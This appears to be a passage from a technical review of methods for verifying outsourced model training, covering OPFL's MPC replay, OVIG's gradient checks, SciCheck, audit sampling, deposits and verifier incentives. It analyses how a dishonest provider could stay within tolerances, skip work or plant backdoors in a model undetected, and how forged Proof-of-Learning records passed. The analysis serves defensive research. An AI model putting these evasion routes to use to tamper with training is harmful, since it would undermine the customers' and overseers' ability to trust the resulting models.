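Su and colleagues base the method on the observation that the gap is "highly structured" and "empirically bounded", but they define neither term. "Structured" appears to mean that the percentile profile keeps roughly the same shape from step to step. "Bounded" means that later honest steps stayed below limits derived from earlier ones.

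The data support the second claim for these three models when the limits include safety factors of 3 to 6. The paper gives no false rejection rates for the limits without those factors, so it's unclear how much of the margin honest steps use.

The evidence for structure is weaker and consists of plots showing the median and spread of the profiles under the boundary. The text doesn't report the size of the gap for any model, a measure of how much the profile's shape varies, or how the gap changes during training. It also doesn't separate truncation error from the error introduced by approximating functions such as the exponential.

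### The floor that fixed point sets

The committee's fixed-point rounding alone can leave a gap of up to half a step, and more accurate arithmetic on the client's GPU can't reduce that gap.

Fixed-point rounding error does not shrink with the gradients. At 16 fractional bits, a rounding error of half a step is 0.8% of a gradient coordinate of 0.001. If that coordinate falls to 0.00002 later in training, the same error is 38% of it. A relative tolerance calibrated early in training could then reject honest clients, although this did not happen in any of the tests.

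Relative limits can also become useless near the floor. OPFL divides each difference by the larger of the two magnitudes plus a small constant $\epsilon$. The difference between two numbers is at most twice the larger magnitude, so the ratio can never exceed 2. A coordinate that the committee rounds to zero has a ratio of about 1. If a tenth of the coordinates were rounded to zero in even one calibration step, the limits at the 95th and 98th percentiles would be at least 3 after multiplying by the safety factor, so no gradient could exceed them.

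The choice of $\epsilon$ changes this, but the paper doesn't give its value. For a GPU gradient of 0.000003 that becomes zero in MPC, the ratio is 0.997 with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and 0.003 with $\epsilon = 10^{-3}$. With the larger $\epsilon$, the relative check on small coordinates is little more than the absolute check rescaled by a constant.

The safety factor can have no effect at low percentiles. In a ReLU network, an inactive unit has a gradient of exactly zero in both the GPU run and the MPC replay. If at least 30% of coordinates match exactly in every calibration step, the limit at the 30th percentile is zero, and multiplying it by three leaves it at zero. An honest step in which only 29% of coordinates matched would then fail the check.

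Both parties could raise small gradients above the floor by multiplying the loss by, say, 1,024 before the backward pass. The calibration would have to use the same multiplier, and large gradients would be more likely to overflow.

#### Is this boundary wider than one between two GPUs?

The tolerance between GPU training and an MPC replay should be much wider than the tolerance between two GPUs. If the replay uses fixed-point numbers with 16 fractional bits, the rounding error in a gradient coordinate of 0.001 can be about 130,000 times as large as in FP32. The replay also approximates some functions, which adds further error.

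However, the published results can't be compared directly. OPFL reports its gap only in plots. The papers also tested different models, with Su and colleagues using Qwen3-4B and BERT-large in *OVIG*. Finally, OVIG compares gradients at two sets of final weights on the same GPU, whereas OPFL compares gradients at the same weights on two kinds of arithmetic.

### When truncation goes badly wrong

If a rare large truncation error occurs in any coordinate of the committee's gradient, the largest difference exceeds $B_\infty$ whatever the safety factor, and an honest client fails the check.

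More fractional bits lower the floor but make this more likely. The table applies the bound for local truncation from Pentyala and colleagues, assuming a 64-bit modulus, products no larger than 1, and one truncation for each of LeNet's 431,000 weights:

| Fractional bits | Step size | Chance of a large error in one replay, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00024 | less than one in a million |
| 16 | 0.000015 | 0.02% |
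| 20 | 0.00000095 | 5% |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | almost 100% |

OPFL's three-party protocol may truncate differently, so these figures only illustrate the conflict. Ma and colleagues suggest using more fractional bits when limited precision causes wrong results in a program. With local truncation, that would also require a larger modulus.

Attrapadung and colleagues put the chance of a large error above 90% for an MNIST run of about 7,000 steps. If that risk is spread evenly across the steps, roughly one step in 3,000 has a large error. An honest client audited 100 times under that system would then have about a 3% chance of failing from these errors alone.

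Where the error occurs also matters. *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020) points out that an activation function can bring a wildly wrong input back into a reasonable range, so training has only a minor error in that round. The error would matter more to a verifier, because the gradient for that example would still be wrong, and in a batch of one no other examples dilute it.

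A simple remedy is to repeat a failed replay with fresh random numbers. A large truncation error is very unlikely to happen twice, but a seriously falsified gradient would fail again. Each failure would require a second replay, and a cheating client close to the boundary would get a second chance to pass. OPFL's procedure doesn't include this step.

### Changing the MPC set-up

A boundary calibrated for one MPC configuration may not suit another. Going from 16 fractional bits to 12 makes the rounding step 16 times larger, which is more than any of OPFL's safety factors allows for, so honest clients could start to fail the check. Going from 16 to 20 makes the step 16 times smaller, so the old boundary would be much looser than necessary.

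A model's accuracy is little help in setting this tolerance. The genome-analysis project found that 12 fractional bits were enough to make its secure and ordinary models indistinguishable in accuracy, but a verifier using 12 bits would round every gradient coordinate smaller than about 0.00012 in magnitude to zero.

The truncation method matters even when the number of bits stays the same. *A Note on Our Submission to Track 4 of iDASH 2019* (2019) describes training models in MPC to classify genetic data. Switching between exact and probabilistic rounding changed the models' accuracy, and probabilistic rounding gave the best result. SPU lets users change the protocol that a program runs on without editing the program, and this can change the truncation method.

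SPU's compiler can also affect the result. When a program multiplies a secret number by two public ones, the compiler multiplies the public numbers first to avoid a truncation. Suppose the program multiplies a secret value of 1,000 by 0.001 twice, with 16 fractional bits. The original order gives about 0.001, but the new order gives zero because $0.001 \times 0.001$ rounds to zero.

Su and colleagues tested none of these changes. Until someone does, a verifier should recalibrate whenever the number format, protocol or compiler version changes.

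### What the manipulation tests found

The first tests used simple forms of cheating. In each run, the client cheated on 400 of 2,000 steps:

| Manipulation | What the client submits | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | an old gradient, computing a new one only every 2, 5 or 10 steps | 0% |
| Reversal | the gradient times −0.5, −1 or −2 | 0% |
| Label flip | a gradient computed with a false label | 0% |
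| Amplification | the gradient times 5 or 10 | 0% |

These are large changes. Reversing a gradient alters it by at least 1.5 times its length, so the result would fall outside almost any reasonable tolerance. The label-flip test works because the client committed to the true label first.

In the second, harder test, the attacker knew the boundary and the committee's gradient, and added a perturbation to the honest gradient to try to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one after the update. The perturbation's length was fixed at $\beta$ times the gradient's. The attacker searched for the perturbation using *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the perturbation to increase the damage and then restores its length. The search ran for 20 rounds from each of three starting points, with a penalty for breaking the boundary.

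With 200 attempts per model and strength, the success rates without any check were:

| $\beta$ | LeNet | BERT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 29.5% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 57% | 35.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 49.5% | 7% |
| 5 | 99% | 72% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 90% | 35% |

With OPFL's check, the success rate was 0% in every case. Four checks adapted from earlier federated-learning systems did much worse, with peak success rates of 89.5–99.5% on LeNet. Those checks limit the size of a gradient or its distance from a public reference but don't repeat the client's computation, so they miss modest changes within the usual range of gradients.

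Some of OPFL's zeros in the table carry little information because the attacks also failed without a check. On Qwen3, no unchecked attack worked until the perturbation was twice as long as the gradient. On LeNet and BERT, the smallest perturbation that worked was 10% of the gradient's length, and the next smaller one tested was 1%.

The boundary may leave room between those two. If honest LeNet coordinates typically differ by one step at 16 fractional bits, the tripled limit is 0.000046. A client who shifted all 431,000 coordinates by that much would add a perturbation of length 0.03. For a gradient of length 1, that means $\beta = 0.03$, and nobody tested that strength.

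Su and colleagues also count an attempt as a failure if the search found no acceptable perturbation and used the honest gradient instead. The results therefore don't show how often a perturbation passed the check but did no harm.

The researchers also tested LeNet with the perturbation confined to the 1% or 10% of coordinates with the largest gradients. Without a check, at most 43% of the 1% attacks and 56.5% of the 10% attacks succeeded, and with OPFL none did. For the 1% attack, the researchers added a condition at the 99th percentile, which the normal rule lacks. For the 10% attack, they dropped all conditions above the 90th percentile and kept $B_\infty$. The second result suggests that $B_\infty$ provides much of the protection against concentrated changes.

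OPFL's tests don't cover secretly computing at lower precision, a kind of cheating that OVIG's tests include. A fixed-point boundary may be poorly suited to catching it. Storing a gradient coordinate of 0.001 in BF16 changes it by at most 0.000004, which is half the maximum error from the committee's own rounding at 16 fractional bits. Running the whole computation in BF16 would cause larger errors, but it is unknown whether they would cross the boundary.

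### What the replay costs

Su and colleagues estimated costs for a smaller LeNet with 61,700 weights. Five clients each computed one gradient per round for 1,000 rounds, with one example per batch:

| Method | Time for 5,000 gradients | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proofs (faster of two versions) | 12,190 s | none |
| MPC for every gradient | 1,920 s | none |
| OPFL, auditing 10% | 192 s | 1.11 |
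| OPFL, auditing 5% | 96 s | 1.12 |
| OPFL, auditing 1% | 19 s | 1.76 |

The saving comes almost entirely from auditing fewer gradients, since each replay still takes about 0.38 seconds. The proof times come from another paper and different hardware, so the comparison with them is rough.

These times exclude communication, which often accounts for most of the running time of an MPC computation. When Ma and colleagues trained a small neural network with SPU, one batch of 128 images took 0.12 seconds on a fast local network and 4.6 seconds on a slower network with a 40-millisecond delay. Committee members from separate organisations would probably have connections more like the slower network.

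The times also leave out the time needed to compute commitments. The committee has to hash every gradient inside MPC, including those it never audits. With SHA-256, which works on 64-byte blocks, one FP32 gradient of this small network takes about 3,900 blocks. Auditing fewer gradients doesn't reduce this work, so hashing could take up most of the total time at low audit rates.

Su and colleagues do not report the overhead for BERT or Qwen3. SPU's slowdown depends heavily on the model. Ma and colleagues measured a 43-fold slowdown for an image generator and a roughly 2,400-fold slowdown for a small network that predicts a time series.

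The deposit is in units of what a client saves by skipping 100 of its 1,000 rounds. With audit rate $p$, it is

$$\frac{1.1}{1-(1-p)^{100}-0.01}.$$

The first two terms of the denominator give the chance that at least one skipped round faces an audit. The 0.01 allows for a 1% chance that an honest client fails at some point in the run. At an audit rate of 10%, each client faces about 100 audits, so the false rejection rate per audit would have to be about 0.01%. The 1,600 honest steps in the tests are too few to confirm a rate that low or to rule out a rate of 0.2%, which would give an honest client an 18% chance of failing at least once.

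### Trusting the committee's arithmetic

OPFL's verdict is reliable only if the committee members running the MPC computation follow the protocol. Su and colleagues assume they do, but their passively secure setting doesn't enforce this, so a dishonest member could change the verdict.

A wrong verdict in OPFL would also be hard to challenge. The batch and both gradients stay secret, so a client who loses its deposit has to trust the committee's statement that the gap was too large. In OVIG, the provider opens its records, and anyone with a GPU can repeat the disputed interval.

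Active security would need a different protocol. Ma and colleagues designed SPU to accept new protocols, but the three included in 2023 were all passively secure. Switching protocols could change how the committee truncates, so the verifier would have to recalibrate the boundary.

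## Testing whether manipulation crosses the boundary

A tolerance that accepts honest runs is useful only if harmful deviations fall outside it. Its quality depends on the gap between the largest discrepancy that honest replays produce and the smallest deviation that does harm. The *margin* of a deviation measures how far outside the tolerance it lies:

$$\text{margin} = \log_{10}\frac{\text{size of the deviation}}{\text{largest discrepancy the check accepts}}.$$

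A deviation with a margin of 3 is 1,000 times the tolerance, so it fails. A margin of 0 puts it exactly on the boundary, and a negative margin means it passes. Sometimes no tolerance can separate harmful changes from honest rounding error. When Jin and colleagues checked inference in BF16, for example, many of the smallest harmful changes were no larger than the rounding error.

Testers can look for the smallest harmful deviation by trying ordinary forms of cheating and measuring how far outside the boundary the results fall. They can also simulate a provider who knows the boundary and does as much damage as possible without crossing it. The second test is harder for a check to pass, because ordinary cheaters don't try to stay inside the boundary.

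### Four ordinary deviations

In OVIG's first test, Su and colleagues used 1,000 intervals, altered 200 of them and left the other 800 honest. The strides ranged from 1 to 4,000 steps, and the boundary was the largest honest difference multiplied by 3. They tried four deviations:

- **Dropped micro-batch.** Training software often splits a batch into smaller micro-batches and adds up their gradients. The provider used nine of these instead of ten.
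- **Stale update.** The provider reused a gradient from an earlier step.
- **Undeclared low precision.** The provider computed in a 16-bit format and stored the results as FP32.
- **Altered input.** The provider changed one token of a text, or 10% of an image.

All the altered intervals failed the check and all the honest ones passed, so the ASR and FRR were both 0%. The average margins with one-step intervals were:

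| Deviation | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 | BERT-large | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped micro-batch | 4.595 | 3.106 | 4.334 | 5.251 |
| Stale update | 5.472 | 3.921 | 4.809 | 6.378 |
| Low precision | 3.98 | 4.10 | 3.34 | 4.35 |
| Altered input | 2.86 | 4.09 | 3.01 | 4.09 |

The smallest margin, 2.86, means the gradient differences were about 720 times the boundary, and the largest, 6.378, means they were about 2.4 million times the boundary. The altered-input result for the two language models is the most informative, because changing a single token is about the smallest possible change to a text.

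Simple arithmetic explains margins of this size. Dropping one of ten micro-batches changes the gradient by something like a tenth of its length, while FP32 rounding typically changes it by about a millionth. FP16 rounds 8,192 times as coarsely as FP32, which would give a margin of about 3.4 after allowing for the safety factor of 3. (The June version of the paper describes the low-precision path as FP8, which should give a margin of more than 5. The reported values fit the revised paper's FP16 better.)

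#### What the average leaves out

Each figure in the table is an average over the altered steps and over the 23 percentiles of the absolute profile. Averaging over percentiles understates how clearly a step fails, because OVIG rejects an interval that breaks the limit at any one percentile. Averaging over steps can hide a step that barely exceeded the limit. If one altered step had a margin of 6 and another had 0.1, the average would be 3.05, even though the second step was only 26% over the limit. The smallest margin of any altered step would be more useful, but Su and colleagues don't report it.

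The margins also depend on the numerical precision used in training, and these tests appear to have used FP32. If honest differences in BF16 grew in proportion to its coarser rounding, every margin would fall by 4.8, and 13 of the 16 average margins would drop below zero. The actual drop could be smaller, since BF16 training usually keeps some of its sums in FP32, but margins measured in FP32 are still weak evidence about a BF16 run.

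A falling learning rate also reduces the margin. If the customer calibrates one-step intervals at the full rate and the schedule later cuts the rate to 1% of that, the same fractional error in a gradient produces a difference about 100 times smaller, and the margin falls by 2. The false update moves the weights less by then, so it can do less harm.

### What a provider can do inside the boundary

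A provider can save little work while staying within an FP32 boundary. Leaving one example out of $N$ changes the average gradient by roughly $1/N$ of its size. If the check tolerates relative differences of about three in a million, the provider could leave out only one example in 300,000. With a tolerance of 1%, it could leave out one in a hundred.

A provider who wants to change a particular answer might need only a small deviation, if it points in the right direction. The second OVIG test simulates a provider who knows the boundary and pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers for 100 steps, as hard as the check permits. An attack succeeds if the model then ranks the wrong answer above the correct one.

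| Model | Success without a check | Success within the boundary | Average push without a check | Average push within the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 0% | 0.618 | 0.0000034 |
| ResNet-152 | 100% | 0% | 2.47 | 0.0000044 |
| BERT-large | 100% | 0% | 0.219 | 0.0000135 |

The "push" is the increase in the model's score for the wrong answer. Staying within the boundary reduced the push by a factor of about 180,000 for Qwen3-4B and 560,000 for ResNet-152, but only about 16,000 for BERT-large.

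For each model, Su and colleagues ran 10,000 examples that it had not trained on and kept the 100 where its first and second choices were closest, which made them easy targets. On Qwen3-4B, the typical unrestricted attack pushed the wrong answer more than twice as far as needed. The typical attack within the boundary pushed it about 1/71,000 of the needed distance.

That shortfall is stronger evidence than the success rate. With 100 targets per model, an observed success rate of 0% is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. But attacks that typically fall short by a factor of 71,000 are unlikely to succeed with a slightly different target or a slightly looser boundary.

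The result still depends on the kind of attack. Su and colleagues varied only the strength of each manipulation, not its shape, so it had to stop growing once it reached the limit at any one percentile, even if it was far below the limits at the others. A provider who could reshape the manipulation to use more of the allowance at every percentile would have a larger effect, but for a typical target the effect would have to grow by several orders of magnitude to succeed. OPFL's designers let the attacker search for a better shape and no attack succeeded, but they tested a different boundary and only single-step attacks.

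The test also measures harm only by whether a chosen prediction changes. It doesn't cover a provider who wants to weaken a model's refusals, plant a backdoor that responds to a hidden phrase, or make the model slightly worse at everything. It doesn't include an image generator either, although the first test included Stable Diffusion.

Finding out how much harm a numerical tolerance allows generally requires experiments. Ge and colleagues, whose system checks differentially private training, can prove a limit on the total deviation it accepts, even if the attacker adapts to earlier checks. But they say the effect of a given deviation on the model may depend strongly on the optimizer state, the direction of the attack and the phase of training, and they estimate that effect only for the attacks they tried.

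### Comparing weights over longer intervals

Honest differences grow larger over a longer stride, so the boundary has to be wider, which leaves more room for an attack. To measure this effect, Su and colleagues repeated the targeted attack at different strides. They compared OVIG with a check based on Jia and colleagues' Proof-of-Learning, which accepts an interval if the L2 distance between the replayed and recorded final weights is no larger than the largest distance between honest replays.

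| Stride | BERT-large, weight distance | Qwen3-4B, weight distance | ResNet-152, weight distance | All three models, OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| 400 | 23% | 31% | 100% | 0% |

These attack success rates come from the June version. The revised paper extends the Qwen3-4B comparison to a stride of 2,000, where every attack succeeded under the weight-distance check and none did under OVIG.

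OVIG also allowed stronger manipulation as the stride grew. On Qwen3-4B, the strongest push it allowed rose roughly a hundredfold, from about a millionth of full strength at a stride of 1 to about one ten-thousandth at strides of 1,500 and 2,000. Even that was too small to change any of the chosen predictions. At a stride of 1, the weight-distance check already allowed about as much as OVIG did at 2,000.

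Su and colleagues suggest choosing the longest stride at which both the false rejection rate and the strongest adaptive attack stay below limits the customer sets. For attacks, they suggest a ten-thousandth of full strength as a practical reference point. The adaptive test is therefore part of setting up an audit, because the published result at 2,000 steps may not hold for a new model or dataset.

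OVIG compares gradients instead of weights, but it also uses a percentile profile instead of a single distance, so its advantage over the weight check doesn't show that gradients are better in themselves. The researchers attribute the advantage to the finer detail of the profile. A percentile profile of the *weight* differences might perform nearly as well, and testing one would separate the two explanations. A loose safety factor doesn't explain the weight check's worse performance, because its published formula has no safety factor, while OVIG's boundary includes a factor of 3.

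### Behavioural checks and benchmark scores

A customer could avoid replay altogether and look for signs of cheating in the model's behaviour. Su and colleagues tried the attack on Qwen3-4B against simplified versions of two such checks:

- A memorisation test, based on work by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, looks at whether the model has improved more on the declared training examples than on unseen ones. The attack succeeded 86% of the time, exactly as often as with no check.
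- A replication test has six other servers repeat the same stretch of training honestly, then asks whether the provider's model behaves like theirs. The attack succeeded 64% of the time.

The memorisation test fails because it only checks for evidence that the model trained on the declared data. In this attack the model did train on that data, and the provider added something else. The replication test limited the attack, cutting the average push from 0.29 under the memorisation test to 0.01, but many of the targets needed an even smaller push. Both results apply to the researchers' own reconstructions of the underlying signals, not to the complete systems that the original papers describe.

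Benchmark scores were no more help. ResNet-152's accuracy barely fell when the provider pushed ten images towards false labels, and each attack altered only 100 steps of a 10,000-step run. The same attack also reached all ten of its targets on Qwen3-4B, whose scores moved in both directions:

| Qwen3-4B | Honest run | Manipulated run |
|---|---|---|
| Next token correct | 91.335% | 91.358% |
| Correct token among the top five | 96.960% | 96.956% |
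| Whole sequence correct | 4.5% | 4.0% |

A customer who sees only the second column would have no reason to suspect anything. Next-token accuracy, the score most customers would look at first, is slightly higher after the attack.

### Deviations outside the claim

Some deviations leave the checked gradients within the boundary however tight it is, and Su and colleagues exclude several of them from OVIG's guarantee.

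With AdamW, a provider could record the right weights at the end of an interval but a false running average in the optimizer state. The gradient check would pass, because the final gradient depends on the weights and the batch. The next interval would also pass, because both the provider's training and the verifier's replay would start from the false average. Xia and colleagues note that, in replay generally, training can take a different course while the weights still look plausible if a checkpoint omits the optimizer's averages. OVIG's revised procedure adds a consistency check on any optimizer state, but tests with a stateless optimizer can't show how well it works.

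The embedding of a rare word missing from the final batch can change without affecting the final gradient, and so without affecting the comparison. Changes in directions where the loss is nearly flat can also have little effect on it. A change that hardly affects this batch could still matter for other inputs, and the adaptive test did not search for such changes.

OVIG's gradient check covers only the weights that the provider may train. The revised version also requires all other weights, which are frozen, to be identical to those in the original model. This check can be exact because honest training never changes frozen weights, so there are no rounding differences to allow for.

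A test of 100 manipulated steps does not show what a provider could achieve by making small deviations, up to the full tolerance, in every interval of a long run.

### Who has tested it

The researchers who designed OVIG also chose its attacks, built the competing checks and ran the experiments. No outside group appears to have published a test of its boundary. The 0% figures therefore support only the claim that, on these models, the attacks the designers tried either landed far outside the boundary or stayed inside it and had almost no effect.

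Proof-of-Learning is a reason to want outside tests. In 2021, Jia and colleagues considered dishonest trainers, including one who submits an invalid training record that still passes verification, and analysed how much work such forgeries would take. A year later, another group published *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, which showed forged records that passed. In 2023, all seven original authors and another researcher published *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. The forged records took less work to produce than honest training, which defeats the purpose of the check.

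OVIG closes one such gap by fixing the starting weights, data order and random seeds before training, which leaves a provider fewer choices to exploit than Proof-of-Learning does. But both schemes depend on a measured tolerance, and Proof-of-Learning looked sound until someone tried to construct records specifically to pass it.

### Judging whether a whole run looks plausible

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) considers the problem in scientific publishing, where one researcher wants to confirm another's training run. Two honest runs that start from different random weights produce different but valid models. A verifier who trains independently therefore has no single correct result to compare with, and instead checks whether the submitted run looks like honest training.

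The verifier first trains a reference model under the published procedure. For every batch, the software records summary statistics such as the loss, the length of the gradient and the spread of its entries. A neural network learns the usual patterns in these statistics and rejects a submitted run if too many of its steps look unusual. A separate rule uses the *effective signal*,

$$E = \frac{\bar{g}^2}{\bar{g}^2 + \sigma^2},$$

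where $\bar{g}$ is the mean of the gradient's entries and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Suppose a cheat flips the sign of a random share $s$ of the entries. Their sizes stay the same but the mean shrinks by a factor of $1-2s$, so the effective signal falls to $(1-2s)^2$ of its honest value. Flipping 10% leaves 64% of the signal, and flipping 30% leaves 16%. SciCheck rejects runs below 40% of the reference value, which catches flips of more than about 14–18% of the entries.

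Checking such statistics can't reveal that a run never happened. In one attack, the trainer stopped early and filled in the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of its own earlier statistics. Given a random fabricated run and a random honest one, no detector picked out the fabricated run more than 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The trainer reports these statistics itself, so it could also submit a set copied from a separate honest run.

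For this reason, SciCheck also replays ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each, starting from recorded checkpoints. It divides the distance between the replayed and recorded final weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment. The tolerance is ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest replays.

Nguyen and colleagues tested three small networks with at most about 500,000 weights. The full system rejected every run with flipped signs or false labels, even at the lowest severity of 10%, and replay accounted for most of its accuracy. When the trainer fabricated 10% of a run, the run passed 31–47% of the time, almost always because none of the ten segments fell in the fabricated part. The system rejected 4.4% of honest runs on the image classifier and none on the other two networks.

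The image classifier's GPU operations did not repeat exactly, so its calibrated tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's reference run. A segment that the trainer never computed has an error of 1, so at a tolerance of 0.84 the margin is only 0.08, compared with at least 2.86 on average in OVIG's first test. In one case, the trainer had computed only 35 of a segment's 50 steps, and the error of 0.58 passed under a tolerance of 0.65. None of SciCheck's attacks were adaptive, so the trainer was not trying to stay within the tolerance.

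## Auditing a whole run: sampling, accumulated deviation and cost

A replay checks one stretch of training, but the customer needs a verdict on the whole run. Replaying everything would take as much computation as training again, so auditors usually check a random sample. Su and colleagues work through an example of an OVIG run of a million steps, which a stride of 2,000 divides into 500 intervals. A committee of verifiers replays 25 of them (5%), and the provider passes only if all 25 pass.

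### Choosing the intervals after commitment

The provider must not be able to predict which intervals the committee will check. In OVIG, the provider first finishes training and publishes a hash of the final model and a Merkle root of all recorded states. The protocol then hashes these together with a public random value that didn't exist when they were published, such as the hash of a later blockchain block, and the result determines the sample.

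Without the later value, the provider could work out in advance which intervals would be sampled. It could then keep changing some harmless detail of its records until the sample missed every altered interval. With 50 altered intervals out of 500, about one attempt in 15 would succeed.

The recorded states also form a chain. Each interval starts from the state that ended the previous one, the first state must match the declared initial weights, and the last must match the returned model. A provider who returns a different model from the one the declared training would produce must therefore falsify at least one interval, but can make the whole change in only one.

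### The chance of catching a deviation

If the provider alters $k$ of $K$ intervals and the committee checks $q$ of them, the chance of checking at least one altered interval is

$$1-\binom{K-k}{q}\Big/\binom{K}{q}\;\approx\;1-\left(1-\frac{k}{K}\right)^{q}.$$

For the 500-interval run, this gives:

| Altered intervals | 25 checked | 50 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
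| 50 | 93% | 99.6% |

The approximation depends on the number of checks and the share of intervals altered, but not on the length of the run. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a provider alters 100 of 1,000 training blocks, and checking ten of the 1,000 catches the provider about 65% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues note that a verifier can use the same formula to choose the number of checks. A 95% chance of catching the provider takes 29 checks if 10% of the run is fabricated and about 300 if 1% is.

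These figures assume that the check catches every altered interval it examines. In one version of *SEDULity* (2025), a design for a blockchain whose participants train models, a check catches a dishonest stage only half the time. With such a check, 25 samples would have a 72% chance, instead of 93%, of catching a provider who altered a tenth of the run.

A long stride makes short bursts of cheating harder to catch. Suppose a provider alters 50 consecutive steps. If the committee checks 5% of individual steps, it catches the provider 92% of the time. If it instead checks 5% of the 2,000-step intervals, it replays the same number of steps but catches the provider only about 5% of the time, because all 50 steps usually fall in one interval. The targeted attacks in OVIG's tests needed only 100 altered steps, so short bursts are a realistic threat.

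The committee can improve its chance of detecting an attack by checking some parts of the run more often. For backdoors and poisoned data, Jin and colleagues suggest checking the block that receives the input at each step. Ge and colleagues suggest checking more often during the phases of training when an attack would do the most damage.

### False rejections add up too

An honest provider also faces 25 checks, and failing one is enough to lose its payment. If each check independently rejects honest work with probability $f$, the chance of failing the audit is $1-(1-f)^{25}$:

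| Source of the rate | Boundary | Rate per check | Honest runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate with the same set-up | raw | 0.433% | 10% |
| Boundary from a different dataset | enlarged 3 times | 1.1% | 24% |
| OVIG's assumption for a whole run | enlarged 3 times | 0.02% (implied) | 0.5% |

Su and colleagues call the assumed 0.5% conservative. Both measured rates come from one-step intervals, so neither applies directly to a stride of 2,000. An audit would also use the enlarged boundary, which should reject fewer honest intervals than the raw one.

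The manipulation tests used the enlarged boundary and rejected none of the 800 honest intervals in each run. For a single run, that is compatible with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 0.37% per check, or 9% over 25 checks. Pooling the runs across four models and six strides gives 19,200 honest intervals, which would support the 0.5% assumption if every set-up had the same false-rejection rate, but the 1.1% result shows that rates can differ considerably between set-ups.

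Honest failures may also cluster. If one interval in an honest run of 500 would fail, the committee has a 5% chance of selecting it, the same as for one altered interval. An honest run's chance of rejection is therefore either zero or at least 5%. For the average across honest runs to be 0.5%, no more than about one run in ten can contain an interval that would fail.

OVIG's five committee members each replay the sample and decide by majority vote. The vote can correct a failure caused by unusual rounding on one member's GPU, but not one caused by an interval that is unusually sensitive to rounding, because most members would then see the same failure. Su and colleagues don't measure how often members disagree.

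### Deposits

A 5% chance of being caught can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Let $R$ be the provider's reward and $L$ the part of its deposit that it loses if it fails. Let $\eta$ be the chance that an honest run fails and $p$ the chance that the audit catches a deviation. Su and colleagues show that honest training pays better when

$$(p-\eta)(R+L) > C_{\text{saved}} + (1-p)V.$$

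The left side is the extra loss a cheating provider should expect from the audit. On the right, $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the computing cost the provider avoids, and $V$ is any private benefit from a successful deviation, such as a payment for planting a backdoor.

Suppose that training costs $24, $\eta$ is 0.5%, and the committee checks 25 of 500 intervals:

| Deviation | Chance of being caught | Reward and deposit needed |
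|---|---|---|
| Skip 1 interval to save $0.05 | 5% | $1 |
| Skip 50 intervals to save $2.40 | 93% | $3 |
| Alter 1 interval for a private gain of $1,000 | 5% | $21,000 |
| Alter 50 intervals for a private gain of $1,000 | 93% | $72 |

The reward has to exceed $24 to make the job worthwhile, so withholding it is enough to deter a provider who only wants to save money. Deterring sabotage in a single interval takes a deposit about 21 times as large as the saboteur's gain. If the committee checked half the intervals, the reward and deposit together would only need to slightly exceed the gain.

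For a stride of 2,000, Su and colleagues list deposits of $2,436 when the committee checks 1% of the run, $493 at 5% and $256 at 10%. The deposit is almost inversely proportional to the sampling rate. Su and colleagues appear to assume that cheating brings no private gain, and these deposits would not deter someone who could earn thousands of dollars by changing one answer.

Frequent false rejections undermine this arrangement. If 10% of honest runs failed, $\eta$ would be larger than the 5% chance of catching one altered interval, and no deposit could satisfy the condition. The formula is slightly too strict, because a cheating provider's honest intervals can also fail by accident. Even so, an honest provider who deposited $493 would lose about $50 on average, twice the cost of training.

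#### Paying the verifiers to check

Deposits deter cheating only if someone checks. But if penalties stop all cheating, a verifier rewarded only for catching cheats earns nothing by checking, and so stops. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes this *verifier's dilemma* and shows that no bounded reward can prevent it in the paper's basic scheme.

*opML* (2024) describes a system for checking machine-learning results on a blockchain and calculates how often the provider cheats in equilibrium. The probability of cheating equals the cost of a check divided by the verifier's gain from catching a cheat. If a check costs $6 and catching a cheat is worth $600, the provider cheats 1% of the time.

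OVIG instead sets a fee that covers the committee's costs and assumes that most members are honest. A lazy member could still vote to accept without replaying anything, and would usually agree with the majority. The customer could discourage this by including decoy intervals with known errors and penalising members who miss them.

### Small deviations in every interval

Checking more intervals can't catch a provider who keeps every interval within the tolerance, since each one would pass. Each OVIG replay starts from the provider's own recorded weights, so the committee never compares the accumulated result of 500 intervals with an honest run.

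In the adaptive test on Qwen3-4B, an attack that stayed within the one-step boundary for 100 steps moved a typical target about 1/71,000 of the way to the wrong answer. If the effect grew linearly with the number of steps, a million steps would move it 14% of the way. At a stride of 2,000, the boundary allowed an attack about 100 times as strong, which would be more than enough to change the answer.

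This extrapolation is crude, because honest gradients may undo some of the push and the learning rate usually falls during a run. But OVIG's published tests don't rule out such an attack.

### Keeping a running total of deviations

Ge and colleagues designed their system for differentially private training to limit this accumulation. A company has a reason to cheat because the noise that protects privacy makes its model less accurate. The system therefore leaves only the gradients to the GPU, while the protected CPU keeps the official weights and adds the noise. If $C$ is the cap on the length of each example's gradient, each step works as follows:

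1. The GPU computes the gradients, caps their lengths, averages them and commits to the result.
2. The CPU rejects the result if it is longer than $C$, apart from a small allowance for rounding. An average of capped gradients can't be longer than the cap.
3. The CPU secretly decides, with probability 10%, whether to recompute the step.
4. The CPU releases the random seed for the noise, so that the GPU can make the same update to its own copy of the model.

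Because the GPU commits first, it can't adapt its answer to the noise or behave honestly only on checked steps.

#### Why one threshold fails

The verifier measures the discrepancy as

$$z = \frac{\|g_{\text{GPU}}-g_{\text{CPU}}\|_2}{C},$$

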